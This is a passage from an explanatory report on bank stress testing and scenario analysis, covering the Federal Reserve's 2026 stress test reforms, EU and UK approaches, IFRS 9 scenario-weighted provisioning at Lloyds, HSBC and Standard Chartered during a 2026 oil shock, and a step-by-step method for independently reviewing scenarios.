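|---|---|
| Larger loan losses | −0.2 |
| Smaller gains on bonds, because interest rates fall less | −0.2 |
| Higher net interest income | +0.5 |
| Other | +0.1 |

The comparison is rough, since only 22 banks took the 2025 test. But the largest item, net interest income, deserves some suspicion. This is what a bank earns on loans and securities minus what it pays for deposits and other borrowing. It rose in 2025, mainly because lending grew, and the models project higher income in a crisis when recent income has been high. Borio and colleagues warned that banks look unusually strong at the start of a stress test run just before a crisis, and models that project income this way would make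 them look even stronger.

### From the fall in capital to a requirement

The Federal Reserve converts each bank's result into a stress capital buffer, which the bank must hold on top of the 4.5% minimum:

buffer = starting CET1 ratio − lowest CET1 ratio + planned dividends

The dividends cover four quarters, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. If the sum is below 2.5%, the buffer is 2.5%.

Suppose a bank's CET1 ratio falls from 13.0% to 10.1% in the scenario, and it plans dividends of 0.4%. Its buffer is 2.9% + 0.4%, or 3.3%, which is above the floor. With $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, that comes to $16.5 billion. The bank must keep its ratio above 4.5% + 3.3%, or 7.8%, and the largest banks have a further surcharge. If the bank drops below 7.8%, it can stay open, but the rules restrict its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses until it recovers.

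The floor matters more when results are mild. For a bank with the same dividends and a fall of 1.6 points, the combined figure for 2026, the formula would give 2.0%, but the floor would raise the buffer to 2.5%. The buffer would rise above 2.5% only if the fall exceeded 2.1 points. Individual banks differ a lot from the combined figure, so the test still determines the buffer for some of them.

### Why the 2026 results left the buffers unchanged

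The 2026 stress test results did not change any bank's buffer. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and its former head of supervision, voted against this. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), he objects to freezing the buffers at outdated levels and says he would have used the 2026 results.

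The data behind the buffers is getting old. Buffers based on the 2025 test reflect what the banks owned at the end of 2024, and the banks' loans grew by about 10% in 2025. Smaller banks in the programme take the test only every other year, so most of those that skipped 2025 have buffers based on their loans at the end of 2023. By 2027 that data will be at least three years old.

The comments concerned proposals from October 2025 to publish the models and invite criticism of them. The Federal Reserve made the changes final on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6 to 1, as Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports. Barr cast the vote against. Most of the details are in 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn:

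- Every year, the Federal Reserve will ask for comments on the scenarios and on any important change to the models.
- Banks with large trading businesses will face two global market shocks a year instead of one, and the larger loss will count.
- From 2028, each bank that takes the test every year will have a buffer based on the average of its last two results.

Because averaging starts in 2028, it will use only models that have been through public comment. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to reduce the year-to-year movement in requirements by about half, with little effect on their overall level.

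Without averaging, a buffer changes each year by the difference between this year's result and last year's. If the buffer is based on the average of two years' results, it changes by half the difference between this year's result and the one from two years ago, because last year's result is in both averages. When results vary randomly around a steady level, the two differences are typically the same size, so averaging halves the typical change in the buffer. When each change in the results is permanent, averaging reduces the typical change by only about 29%.

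Averaging also delays the response to real changes in risk. Suppose a bank moves into riskier loans and its result rises permanently from 3% to 5%. Its buffer is 4% in the first year and reaches 5% only in the second. With $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the requirement is $5 billion too low for a year. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) similarly objects that averaging makes requirements less volatile without making banks less fragile.

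### How the EU and UK tests differ

The EBA coordinates the EU-wide test every two years. It published the final method for the 2027 test in November 2026. The EU and UK tests rely much more on banks' own calculations than the US test does:

| | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who projects the losses | The Federal Reserve, with its own models | Banks, within common limits, and supervisors challenge the results | Banks, and the Bank of England adjusts the results |
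| What happens to lending in the scenario | Balance sheet stays the same size | Balance sheet stays the same size and mix | Banks keep meeting demand for loans |
| Effect on capital | A formula sets a binding buffer | Informs guidance that supervisors expect banks to follow | Informs buffers that policymakers set by judgement |

All EU banks use the same scenario, and each projects its losses with its own models. These can reflect details of the bank's loans that a common model misses, but the bank has an interest in projecting small losses. The EBA's rules therefore set limits, such as minimum losses and maximum income, and supervisors question figures that look optimistic. The Federal Reserve avoids this conflict of interest by running its own models, but an error in one of them affects every bank.

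In the EU test, banks must also assume a static balance sheet, in which they replace each repaid loan with a similar one. Without this rule, a bank could raise its projected ratio by assuming it would lend less. The invented bank from earlier saw its capital fall to £6.6 billion against £60 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 11%. If it could assume that it would shrink those assets by 10% by not renewing loans, its ratio would be 6.6 / 54, or 12.2%, without any new capital. Half the banks in the ECB's reverse stress test planned to reduce or stop new business, which would deepen the recession if they all did it at once.

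Assuming a static balance sheet is unrealistic, because banks do cut lending in a crisis. But supervisors want to know whether banks would have enough capital to keep lending, which a forecast of their actual behaviour wouldn't show. A bigger drawback is that the assumption leaves out growth. If a bank doubles its property lending the year after the test, its result describes a much safer bank than it has become.

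In the EBA's 2025 test of 64 banks, the combined CET1 ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points, to about 12%. It fell by 3.5 points in the UK test of the same year and by 1.6 points in the US test of 2026. These falls can't be compared directly as measures of the banks' safety, because the scenarios, the treatment of income and the banks' businesses all differ. A fair comparison would require running the same loans through all three tests.

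### Publishing the models

Banks argue that supervisors should publish their models so that banks can see and challenge them, because the sums involved are large. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a change of one percentage point in the buffer means $5 billion. In December 2024, industry groups sued the Federal Reserve for more transparency and a greater say in how it makes the rules. The groups also say that a predictable requirement helps banks to plan, so they don't need to hold spare capital against an unexpected result.

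Outsiders can find errors that the Federal Reserve's staff have missed. Comments on the 2026 scenarios have already led the Federal Reserve to reduce the market shocks to some commodities and certain mortgage-backed securities.

The weakness of this process is that the banks subject to the capital requirements have the most reason to comment. Suppose a model has ten errors that each make a bank's buffer 0.05 points too high, and ten that each make it 0.05 points too low. The errors cancel out, so the buffer is correct. If banks report nine of the errors that raise the buffer and only one that lowers it, correcting those ten leaves the buffer 0.4 points too low, even though each correction was justified. Researchers and consumer groups could report the other errors, but few of them have the banks' data or staff.

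The main argument against publishing the model is that banks could change what they own to suit it. Barr (2025) warns in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that such gaming and less cautious models would both make the projections too optimistic. He also fears an "ossified exercise" that gives false comfort.

Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 6% in a crisis, but the model projects 6% for one and 4% for the other. A bank has $50 billion of each, so its projected loss is $5 billion. If it moves $20 billion into the second kind, the projected loss falls to $4.6 billion, but the true loss is still $6 billion. If other banks do the same, they will all hold more of the loans whose losses the model underestimates, and an error in the model will become a risk to the whole banking system.

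A supervisor quoted by the risk managers' association GARP (2026) replies that examiners can watch for changes in banks' portfolios and act on them. This is partly convincing, since the Federal Reserve collects detailed data from each bank and would probably notice a shift as large as $20 billion. But the Federal Reserve must now seek public comment before it can use important changes to a model, so correcting the 4% could take a year or more. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's supervisor had to publish its whole model, and it never updated the model's estimates before the two companies failed.

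The timing of publication can limit some of the gaming. The Federal Reserve published its proposed 2026 scenarios in October 2025 but tested what banks owned on 31 December, so banks had about two months to adjust their holdings. A Federal Reserve memo (2025) proposes moving the test date to 30 September. Banks could not adjust their holdings to scenarios published after that date, but they could still adjust to the models, because most of a model stays the same from one year to the next.

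It seems reasonable for the Federal Reserve to publish how its models work and how accurate they have been, since a public authority should be able to defend a binding requirement. It is harder to decide whether it must also consult before each correction. If the rules let it correct an underestimated loss immediately and take comments afterwards, they would keep most of the accountability and give banks less time to exploit an error.

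### One scenario or several

When supervisors use a single scenario, banks also learn which risks will not affect their capital requirements. Interest rates fall in the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario, so the test would miss another bank as exposed to rising rates as Silicon Valley Bank was. Inflation also falls in the scenario, but 24 days after the Federal Reserve published the final version, a war began that closed the Strait of Hormuz, and fuel prices jumped.

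The second market shock is a small step towards using several scenarios. Suppose one shock has interest rates falling and the other has them rising:

| | Loss if rates fall | Loss if rates rise | Loss that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | $8 billion | $3 billion | $8 billion |
| Bank B | $3 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |

If supervisors had tested only the first shock, Bank B would have had to hold much less capital than Bank A despite taking similar risk. But the two $8 billion losses can't be added to estimate the damage to the banking system, because rates can't rise and fall at once. Either event would cost the two banks $11 billion together.

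Counting only the largest loss also tends to raise requirements as supervisors add scenarios, even if the new ones are no worse than the first, because the model's estimates contain random errors. Suppose each scenario would actually cost a bank 3 points of capital, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The largest estimate is then 3.28 points on average with two scenarios and about 3.5 with four. Supervisors could correct for this by making each scenario slightly less severe.

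Another approach is to run many scenarios but not tie them to a formula. Barr argued in September 2025 for separating capital levels from the test results and tailoring those levels more closely to each lender, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, goes further and wants supervisors to stop relying on the test to set capital requirements, 鲍 reports. Appel wants them to use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

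A supervisor with this freedom could test rising rates one year and a cyberattack the next, without having to defend the effect on every bank's buffer. Banking Dive quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren's objection to making requirements more predictable: "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide." But if a bank's requirement depends on judgement rather than a formula, its managers have more reason to lobby, and a supervisor under political pressure can lower the requirement without openly changing a rule. Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, told Banking Dive that Barr's alternative would be poor policy and inconsistent with the law.

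A mixed system would keep one main scenario for the formula and add others that have no automatic effect on capital. The Federal Reserve has tried this with exploratory scenarios. It works only if supervisors act on the results of the added scenarios, which is harder when every bank has enough capital under the main test.

### Whether tested banks lend less

A bank that has to raise its capital ratio can add capital or reduce its risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has £7.2 billion of capital and £60 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12%, and needs 13%. It can raise £0.6 billion of capital or cut its risk-weighted assets by almost 8%, to £55.4 billion. Shareholders often prefer to cut the assets because new shares dilute their ownership.

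To find out what banks do, researchers can't just compare tested banks with others. Supervisors mostly test large banks, whose lending may change for reasons that have nothing to do with the test. The studies deal with this in different ways:

| Study | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018), *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* | Loans to large companies by tested and untested US banks, before and after the tests began | Tested banks lent less, especially to risky borrowers |
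| Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues (2020), *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* | US banks that the tests affected more or less, across local markets | The most affected banks moved lending to safer areas and charged more for small loans, but total credit did not fall |
| Bassett and Berrospide (2018), *The Impact of Post Stress Tests Capital on Bank Lending* | US banks for which the Federal Reserve's models implied more or less capital than the banks' own models | No evidence that the extra capital unduly restricted loan growth |
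| Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2019), *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* | European banks inside and outside a 2011 exercise that raised capital requirements | Affected banks cut lending instead of raising capital |

The European study has the most convincing design. The EBA chose banks in order of size within each country until it covered at least half of the national banking system. A medium-sized bank could therefore be included in one country but left out in another where banks were larger, so Gropp and colleagues could compare included and excluded banks of similar size. Companies that relied heavily on banks in the exercise grew their assets about four percentage points more slowly than companies that relied on them less.

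However, the exercise took place during the euro area debt crisis, when investors were reluctant to buy bank shares. It also gave banks only until mid-2012 to meet the higher requirements. The effect would probably be smaller in calm times, when a bank can build up capital gradually from its profits.

The US findings can be reconciled if tested banks withdraw from risky areas and smaller banks take over, because the tested banks then lend less but total credit doesn't fall. Cortés and colleagues found this pattern in small business lending. The withdrawal isn't necessarily harmful, since a test that makes banks hold more capital against risky loans should make some of those loans unattractive. But the risk may move to lenders outside the test, where supervisors know less about it.

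### Steady or cyclical severity

The lending evidence also bears on how severe a scenario should be at different points in the economic cycle. If banks cut lending most when requirements rise in a crisis, it is better to raise requirements beforehand, which the Federal Reserve's scenarios try to do. Under the Fed's 2019 framework, unemployment in the scenario normally rises by three to five percentage points, or by more if it would otherwise peak below 10%.

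Suppose each one-point rise in unemployment lowers a bank's CET1 ratio by 0.4 points. In a boom, with unemployment at 4%, the scenario raises unemployment by six points and the bank's ratio falls by 2.4 points. In a recession, with unemployment at 7%, a typical rise of four points lowers the ratio by 1.6 points. Unless the floor applies, the bank's required buffer is therefore 0.8 points lower in the recession, so it has more room to lend.

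The argument for keeping severity steady is that it makes results comparable from year to year and requirements easier to predict. Supervisors can then vary capital requirements with the countercyclical capital buffer, which they raise in good times and lower in a crisis. The Bank of England uses this buffer actively, but the Federal Reserve kept it at zero from its introduction in 2016 through 2025. So in the US, a steadier scenario would remove most of the adjustment for the cycle unless the Federal Reserve also began to use the buffer.

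A scenario that gets harsher in good times may still not raise capital requirements, because the banks' income rises too, as it did in the 2026 test. Supervisors could limit how much of a recent rise in income the models carry into the crisis, which would be a smaller change than redesigning the scenario.

In good times, political pressure is usually to lower capital requirements. *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (Barr, 2026) opposes a package of capital rules from March 2026, partly because of its combined effect with the stress-test changes. After the June stress-test results, large banks paid out more to shareholders through dividends and buybacks than in the previous record year, 2019. They were allowed to because they had all passed, but banks would find it hard to replace that capital once a crisis begins.

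## How lenders use scenarios and have them reviewed

A bank's own scenarios affect its profit every quarter through provisions, the amounts it deducts in advance for loans it expects to go bad. A supervisor's stress test, by comparison, changes the bank's capital requirement once a year at most. IFRS 9, the accounting standard that most countries outside the US use, requires lenders to estimate loan losses under several scenarios and weight each estimate by the scenario's probability.

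Suppose a lender expects to lose 1.0% of its loans in its central scenario, 0.7% in an upside scenario and 2.6% in a downside scenario. It gives them weights of 60%, 15% and 25%:

0.60 × 1.0% + 0.15 × 0.7% + 0.25 × 2.6% = 1.355%, or about 1.36%

On the invented bank's £40 billion of business loans, that comes to £542 million, compared with £400 million from the central scenario alone. The weighted figure is higher because a downturn adds 1.6 percentage points to losses, while an upturn saves only 0.3. The result depends on the downside weight, here with the central scenario taking up the difference:

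| Downside weight | Central weight | Provision rate | Provision on £40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 70% | 1.20% | £478 million |
| 25% | 60% | 1.36% | £542 million |
| 35% | 50% | 1.52% | £606 million |

An error in the downside loss matters too. If a downturn would cost 4% of the loans rather than the assumed 2.6%, the provision is £140 million too low, as it would be if the downside weight were set about 22 percentage points too low.

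Provisions do little to prepare a lender for a rare event. If the lender adds a scenario with a 1% probability and a 10% loss, and takes that 1% from the central scenario, the provision rises by only £36 million. If the event happens, nearly all of the £4 billion loss has to come out of profits and capital.

Under IFRS 9, provisions can also jump when a loan's risk of default rises significantly. For a healthy loan, the lender counts only losses from defaults in the next 12 months. After such a rise, the loan moves to "stage 2", and the lender counts losses over the loan's whole life. For example, ignoring interest and repayments, a five-year loan with a 1% chance of default each year and a 40% loss if it defaults has a provision of 0.4%. If the annual chance rises to 2% and the loan moves to stage 2, the chance of default over five years is 9.6% and the provision is 3.8%, almost ten times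 as much.

### What large banks disclosed in 2026

When the Strait of Hormuz closed, banks had a few weeks to decide whether their scenarios still made sense. These are the weights that three of them used:

| Bank | Scenario weights | Provision compared with the central scenario alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyds, end of March | Upside 30%, central 30%, downside 30%, severe 10% | 12% higher |
| HSBC, loans to companies and institutions, end of June | Upside 5%, central 75%, downside 15%, severe 5% | 16% higher |
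| Standard Chartered, end of June | Central 40%, long Middle East conflict 30%, Bank of England stress test 30% | 19% higher |

The Lloyds weights are inferred. Lloyds Banking Group's *Q1 2026 Interim Management Statement* (2026) gives provisions of £2,588 million, £2,982 million, £3,779 million and £5,383 million for the four scenarios, and these weights reproduce the reported total of £3,343 million exactly. Lloyds puts much less weight on its central scenario than HSBC does, but its provision rises less because it also gives 30% to an upside. Banks' downside weights are therefore not very informative to compare without their scenarios.

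HSBC's central scenario in March predated the war, and its downside scenarios for most markets described a fall in demand caused by US tariffs, which fit an energy shock poorly. So it added a fifth scenario for a regional conflict and gave it a 30% weight, taking 25 percentage points from the central scenario and five from the upside. By June it had dropped the fifth scenario and rewritten the others. The severe scenario's weight stayed at 5% even though its content changed. The UK policy rate in that scenario now rose to 4.7% instead of falling to 1.4%. The provision on company and institutional loans under it went from $4.5 billion to $6.2 billion, although the loans had grown by only about 3%.

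The oil price and the economy then followed different HSBC scenarios. Brent peaked in the second quarter in the central scenario, while in the downside scenario it reached about $135 by the end of the year and the bank's main markets went into recession. In October, Brent averaged $124, close to the downside path, but the EIA still expected US growth of 2.1% for the year, the same as in HSBC's central scenario. A recession could still follow, since US output in the downside scenario doesn't reach its low until early 2027. But a small set of scenarios ties each oil price to one outcome for the economy, and changing the scenarios' weights doesn't change those pairings.

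Standard Chartered tries to avoid this problem by simulating 50 scenarios, each with a weight of 2%. Their range is based mainly on how much economies have varied since 1990. The simulations raised provisions by only $28 million above the $929 million in the central scenario. Management used its judgement to add another $149 million, about five-sixths of the total increase, mostly by recalculating with the three scenarios in the table.

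UK banks' provisions as a share of loans barely changed in the first quarter, according to Deloitte's *IFRS 9* (2026). Some lenders released money they had set aside for tariff risks while adding money for the war. Lloyds, for example, added £151 million for the war and released £50 million held against tariffs and political disruption. Lloyds' *2026 Half-Year Results* (2026) shows a net charge from updated scenarios of £101 million for the first quarter and £80 million for the first half, so the bank released a net £21 million or so in the second quarter, shortly before attacks on tankers resumed.

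### From unemployment and property prices to losses

A lender calculates the loss in each scenario by multiplying the chance of default by the amount owed and by the loss given default, the share of the debt it fails to recover. For mortgages, unemployment mainly affects the chance of default, and house prices mainly affect the loss given default.

Suppose a borrower owes £180,000 on a £200,000 house, and selling a repossessed house costs 10% of the price. The default rate is 1% when unemployment is 5%, and each extra point of unemployment multiplies it by 1.3:

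| Unemployment | Fall in house prices | Default rate | Sale proceeds | Loss given default | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 1.0% | £162,000 | 10% | 0.10% |
| 9% | 10% | 2.9% | £162,000 | 10% | 0.29% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.0% | £126,000 | 30% | 0.30% |
| 9% | 30% | 2.9% | £126,000 | 30% | 0.86% |

Higher unemployment alone adds 0.19 percentage points to the loss, and lower house prices alone add 0.20. Together they add 0.76, because more borrowers default and each default costs more. A lender that added the two separate estimates would miss about half of the increase.

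An unprecedented shock can break this chain in several places. Unemployment may stop predicting income well, as happened in the pandemic. The model may also get the direction of an effect wrong. Standard Chartered found that higher commodity prices count as favourable in some of its corporate models, which is reasonable for an oil producer but not for an airline.

The shock may also be outside the range of the data. Suppose unemployment stayed between 5% and 8% in the years used to estimate the mortgage model. A straight line that adds 0.4 percentage points to the default rate for each point of unemployment would fit those years almost as well as the multiplier of 1.3, and both give a default rate of 2.2% at 8% unemployment. At 12% unemployment, the straight line gives 3.8% and the multiplier gives 6.3%, and the lender cannot tell from the past data which is right.

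Some shocks also reach borrowers by a route the model doesn't include. NatWest Markets' *Interim Results 2026* (2026) lists UK GDP, world GDP and unemployment among the most important economic drivers for UK loans. A model with only those inputs wouldn't respond to a fuel shock until the whole economy slowed, but a haulier could be in trouble months earlier.

For such borrowers, the lender can work from their accounts instead. A haulier might have £100 million of revenue, £25 million of fuel costs and £65 million of other costs, leaving £10 million to cover £5 million of interest. If it can pass on half of any increase in fuel costs to customers, a 40% rise reduces that £10 million to £5 million, which is just enough to pay the interest. A larger rise would leave it unable to cover its interest.

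The invented bank has lent £8 billion to heavy fuel users. Suppose their accounts show that a fifth of them, by loan value, could not cover their interest in the scenario. If half of those default and the bank loses 40% of what they owe, it loses £8 billion × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = £0.32 billion, or 4% of these loans. The weakest assumption is that half default, because that share depends on how long the shock lasts and how much cash the companies have.

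### Manual adjustments

When a lender doesn't trust its models to cover a risk, it can add an amount by hand, called an overlay or a post-model adjustment. In June 2026 Standard Chartered held $173 million of overlays for the Middle East conflict. The largest was $100 million for petrochemical companies. It covered $1.6 billion of exposure to clients already on the bank's watch list, and equalled about 6% of that exposure. The bank's total exposure to the sector was $7.6 billion.

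Banks rely on these adjustments to very different degrees. At Standard Chartered in June, they made up 11% of all provisions and 35% of modelled provisions, up from 21% six months earlier. They were about 5% of total provisions at Lloyds Banking Group and 4% at HSBC, though HSBC's total leaves out companies already in default. Annual reports for 2025, mostly written before the war or just as it began, showed the adjustments falling on average while lending grew, according to Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks 2026* (2026).

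An overlay is often the only quick way to respond to a new event. But it can count a loss twice if the scenarios already include the event, and managers can use it to smooth profits by building it up in good quarters and releasing it in bad ones. A lender can limit both problems by recording each overlay's cause, calculation, and release condition. An auditor can check a condition such as "when the weighted scenarios include an oil price above $120 for two quarters", but "when the risk has passed" is too vague.

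### Limits on concentrated lending

A lender can also use a scenario to work out how much it should lend to one kind of borrower. International rules generally cap loans to a single borrower, or a group of connected ones, at 25% of Tier 1 capital. If the invented bank's £8 billion of fuel-heavy loans is split into 40 loans of £200 million, each is only 2.3% of its capital, far below the cap, but one fuel shock could hurt all 40 borrowers.

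A lender can set a scenario limit by dividing the loss its board will accept by the loss rate in the scenario. If the board will accept a £200 million loss on these loans and the loss rate is 4%, the limit is £5 billion. The bank is £3 billion over the limit, so it needs to let some loans run off, take more collateral or buy protection from another investor. The 4% rate assumes that half of the companies that can't cover their interest default. If all of them default, the loss rate is 8% and the limit drops to £2.5 billion. The board should see both limits, because the £5 billion figure alone looks more certain than it is.

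### Capital and funding plans

A capital plan must leave room for losses above the provisions. Lloyds Banking Group has a CET1 requirement of about 12% and aims for about 13%. The extra point is worth £2.4 billion on its £240.8 billion of risk-weighted assets. If its severe scenario became certain, its provisions would have to rise by £2.0 billion, using up most of that margin before tax. This comparison leaves out changes in income and risk weights, so it isn't a stress test, but it is a quick way to check whether a bank's margin is roughly the right size.

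For funding, the timing of withdrawals can matter more than the total. The invented bank has £20 billion of cash and government bonds, and £18 billion of uninsured deposits. Suppose £5 billion of the £20 billion is cash, and the bank needs three days to turn bonds into cash. If a quarter of the uninsured deposits leave on each of two days, the bank can pay the first day's £4.5 billion but is £4 billion short on the second, while still owning £15 billion of bonds. It could avoid this by placing bonds with the central bank in advance, so that it can borrow against them within hours. A liquidity ratio that covers a month would not reveal the problem.

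The ECB found some banks' plans too optimistic. Any plan to raise cash or capital should work even when other banks are trying to do the same.

### Warning signs that start a plan

A plan is more useful if the lender decides beforehand what will set it in motion. These are invented examples for a fuel shock:

| Warning sign | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Brent spot price above the futures price | By $10 for a week | Ask hauliers and airlines how much fuel they have bought in advance |
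| Diesel price | 40% above last year's average | Stop new unsecured loans to heavy fuel users and update the capital plan |
| Late payments by heavy fuel users | Twice the usual rate | Raise provisions and suspend share buybacks |

The first action is deliberately cheap because most early warnings are false. Suppose a damaging shock happens in 2% of years. A sign that appears in 80% of those years and in 10% of the others will appear in 11.4% of all years, and a shock will follow in only 14% of the years when it appears. A lender that stopped lending every time it saw the sign would lose a lot of good business and would probably start ignoring it. It makes more sense to start with phone calls and take costly steps only when borrowers start paying late.

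### Independent review, step by step

The team that wrote a scenario will have trouble finding its mistakes. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. Reviewers need influence because without it managers can change the assumptions of a model whose results they dislike, as Silicon Valley Bank's managers did.

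The reviewer starts by recalculating the results from the inputs. Standard Chartered's figures pass. Its two bad scenarios would raise provisions by $83 million and $450 million, and 30% of each adds up to $160 million. A separate $17 million adjustment, mainly for retail loans, brings the total to the $177 million it reported. For HSBC's company and institutional loans, the published weights give about $2.15 billion, 2% more than the reported $2.1 billion. A small gap is acceptable if someone can explain it, and this one plausibly arises because HSBC moves more loans into stage 2 when it runs a bad scenario at full weight.

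Recalculation also catches clerical errors. In Standard Chartered's year-by-year growth figures, Singapore's path is the same in both bad scenarios, averaging 1.6% a year, but the bank's summary gives an average of 0.6% for the harsher one. Most likely somebody copied a row into the wrong table. This may not have affected the provisions, but a reviewer would want to check which path the models used.

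Next, the reviewer varies one assumption at a time. For the earlier mortgage with 9% unemployment and a 30% fall in house prices, the results are:

| Change | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.86% |
| Unemployment is 10% | 1.11% |
| House prices fall 40% | 1.14% |
| Selling a house costs 20% of its price | 1.08% |
| Unemployment is 10% and house prices fall 40% | 1.49% |

The cost of selling a house matters almost as much as an extra percentage point of unemployment, though it would rarely appear in a summary of the scenario. The last row changes assumptions together, because changing them one at a time misses their combined effect.

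The third step is to run a rival model that uses different evidence, because two statistical models estimated on the same recessions will probably agree even if both are wrong. For the loans to heavy fuel users, the calculation from borrowers' accounts is a better rival than a second statistical model. If the statistical model predicts a loss of £80 million and the calculation gives £320 million, the reviewer should find the cause of the difference before anyone averages the two. The statistical model may omit fuel prices, or the accounts may date from before the borrowers bought fuel in advance.

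Then the reviewer checks that the scenario's numbers fit its story. In Lloyds Banking Group's central scenario in March 2026, higher energy prices push up inflation and delay interest-rate cuts. In its severe scenario, unemployment is above 10% and the Bank of England's interest rate averages 0.34% in 2027, which fits a collapse in demand. But if the energy shock got worse, interest rates might well rise, as they do in HSBC's rewritten scenarios, and mortgage borrowers would face higher payments while losing their jobs. A reviewer would therefore ask for a second severe scenario with high rates. Deloitte notes that some UK lenders have added one.

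Finally, the authors write down what would show that the scenario is wrong. They need separate tests for the market response and the loss, because the trigger may never happen in the exact form they described. For the fuel scenario, they might write that if diesel stays 40% above last year's average for six months, the loss estimate is too high when fewer than 5% of heavy fuel users are paying late and too low when more than 20% are. Unless they write this down beforehand, they can explain away almost any outcome. Backtests on milder events can provide evidence sooner, with the limits described earlier.

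### Which guidance applies

US guidance on this kind of review changed on 17 April 2026, when the three federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other texts they withdrew, including a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and a booklet for bank examiners. The list does not include the regulators' 2012 guidance on stress testing.

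The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion of assets. It covers checking a model's design, comparing its output with real outcomes, and monitoring it in use. It also applies to models bought from outside suppliers. It recommends reviewing models together as well as one by one, because several may depend on the same assumption. This matters especially for scenarios because one wrong path for unemployment can distort the estimated losses on every type of loan.

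The guidance's definition of a model leaves out simple arithmetic in spreadsheets, so a bank could argue that its scenario weights and overlays are outside the scope, even though they can change provisions more than the models do. The guidance also excludes generative AI, though the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance is not binding, and the Federal Reserve will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The Federal Reserve can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

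In Europe, the EBA's guidelines on banks' own stress tests took effect in January 2019, and the Bank of England's principles for managing model risk took effect in May 2024. Lenders should check for later amendments before relying on either. European supervisors also instruct individual banks. After their 2025 review, they required some to improve the stress tests in their internal capital assessments, according to a summary by the consultancy iason (2026).

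### A checklist for accepting or rejecting a scenario

A reader should send the scenario back if the answer to any of the first four questions is no. If the answer to any other question is no, that is a reason to use the scenario only for a limited purpose until the authors fix the problem.

1. Do the authors give separate evidence for the trigger, the market response and the loss?
2. Does the scenario affect the lender's largest exposures, including its funding?
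3. Do interest rates, inflation and property prices move in ways that fit the story?
4. Can somebody outside the team reproduce the result from the inputs?
5. Do the authors show what happens if the event lasts twice as long?
6. Do they show the loss when the two most important assumptions are both wrong?
7. Does every manual adjustment have a cause, a calculation and a condition for release?
8. Would the lender's planned actions still work if other lenders did the same?
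9. Did the authors write down, with numbers and dates, what would prove them wrong?
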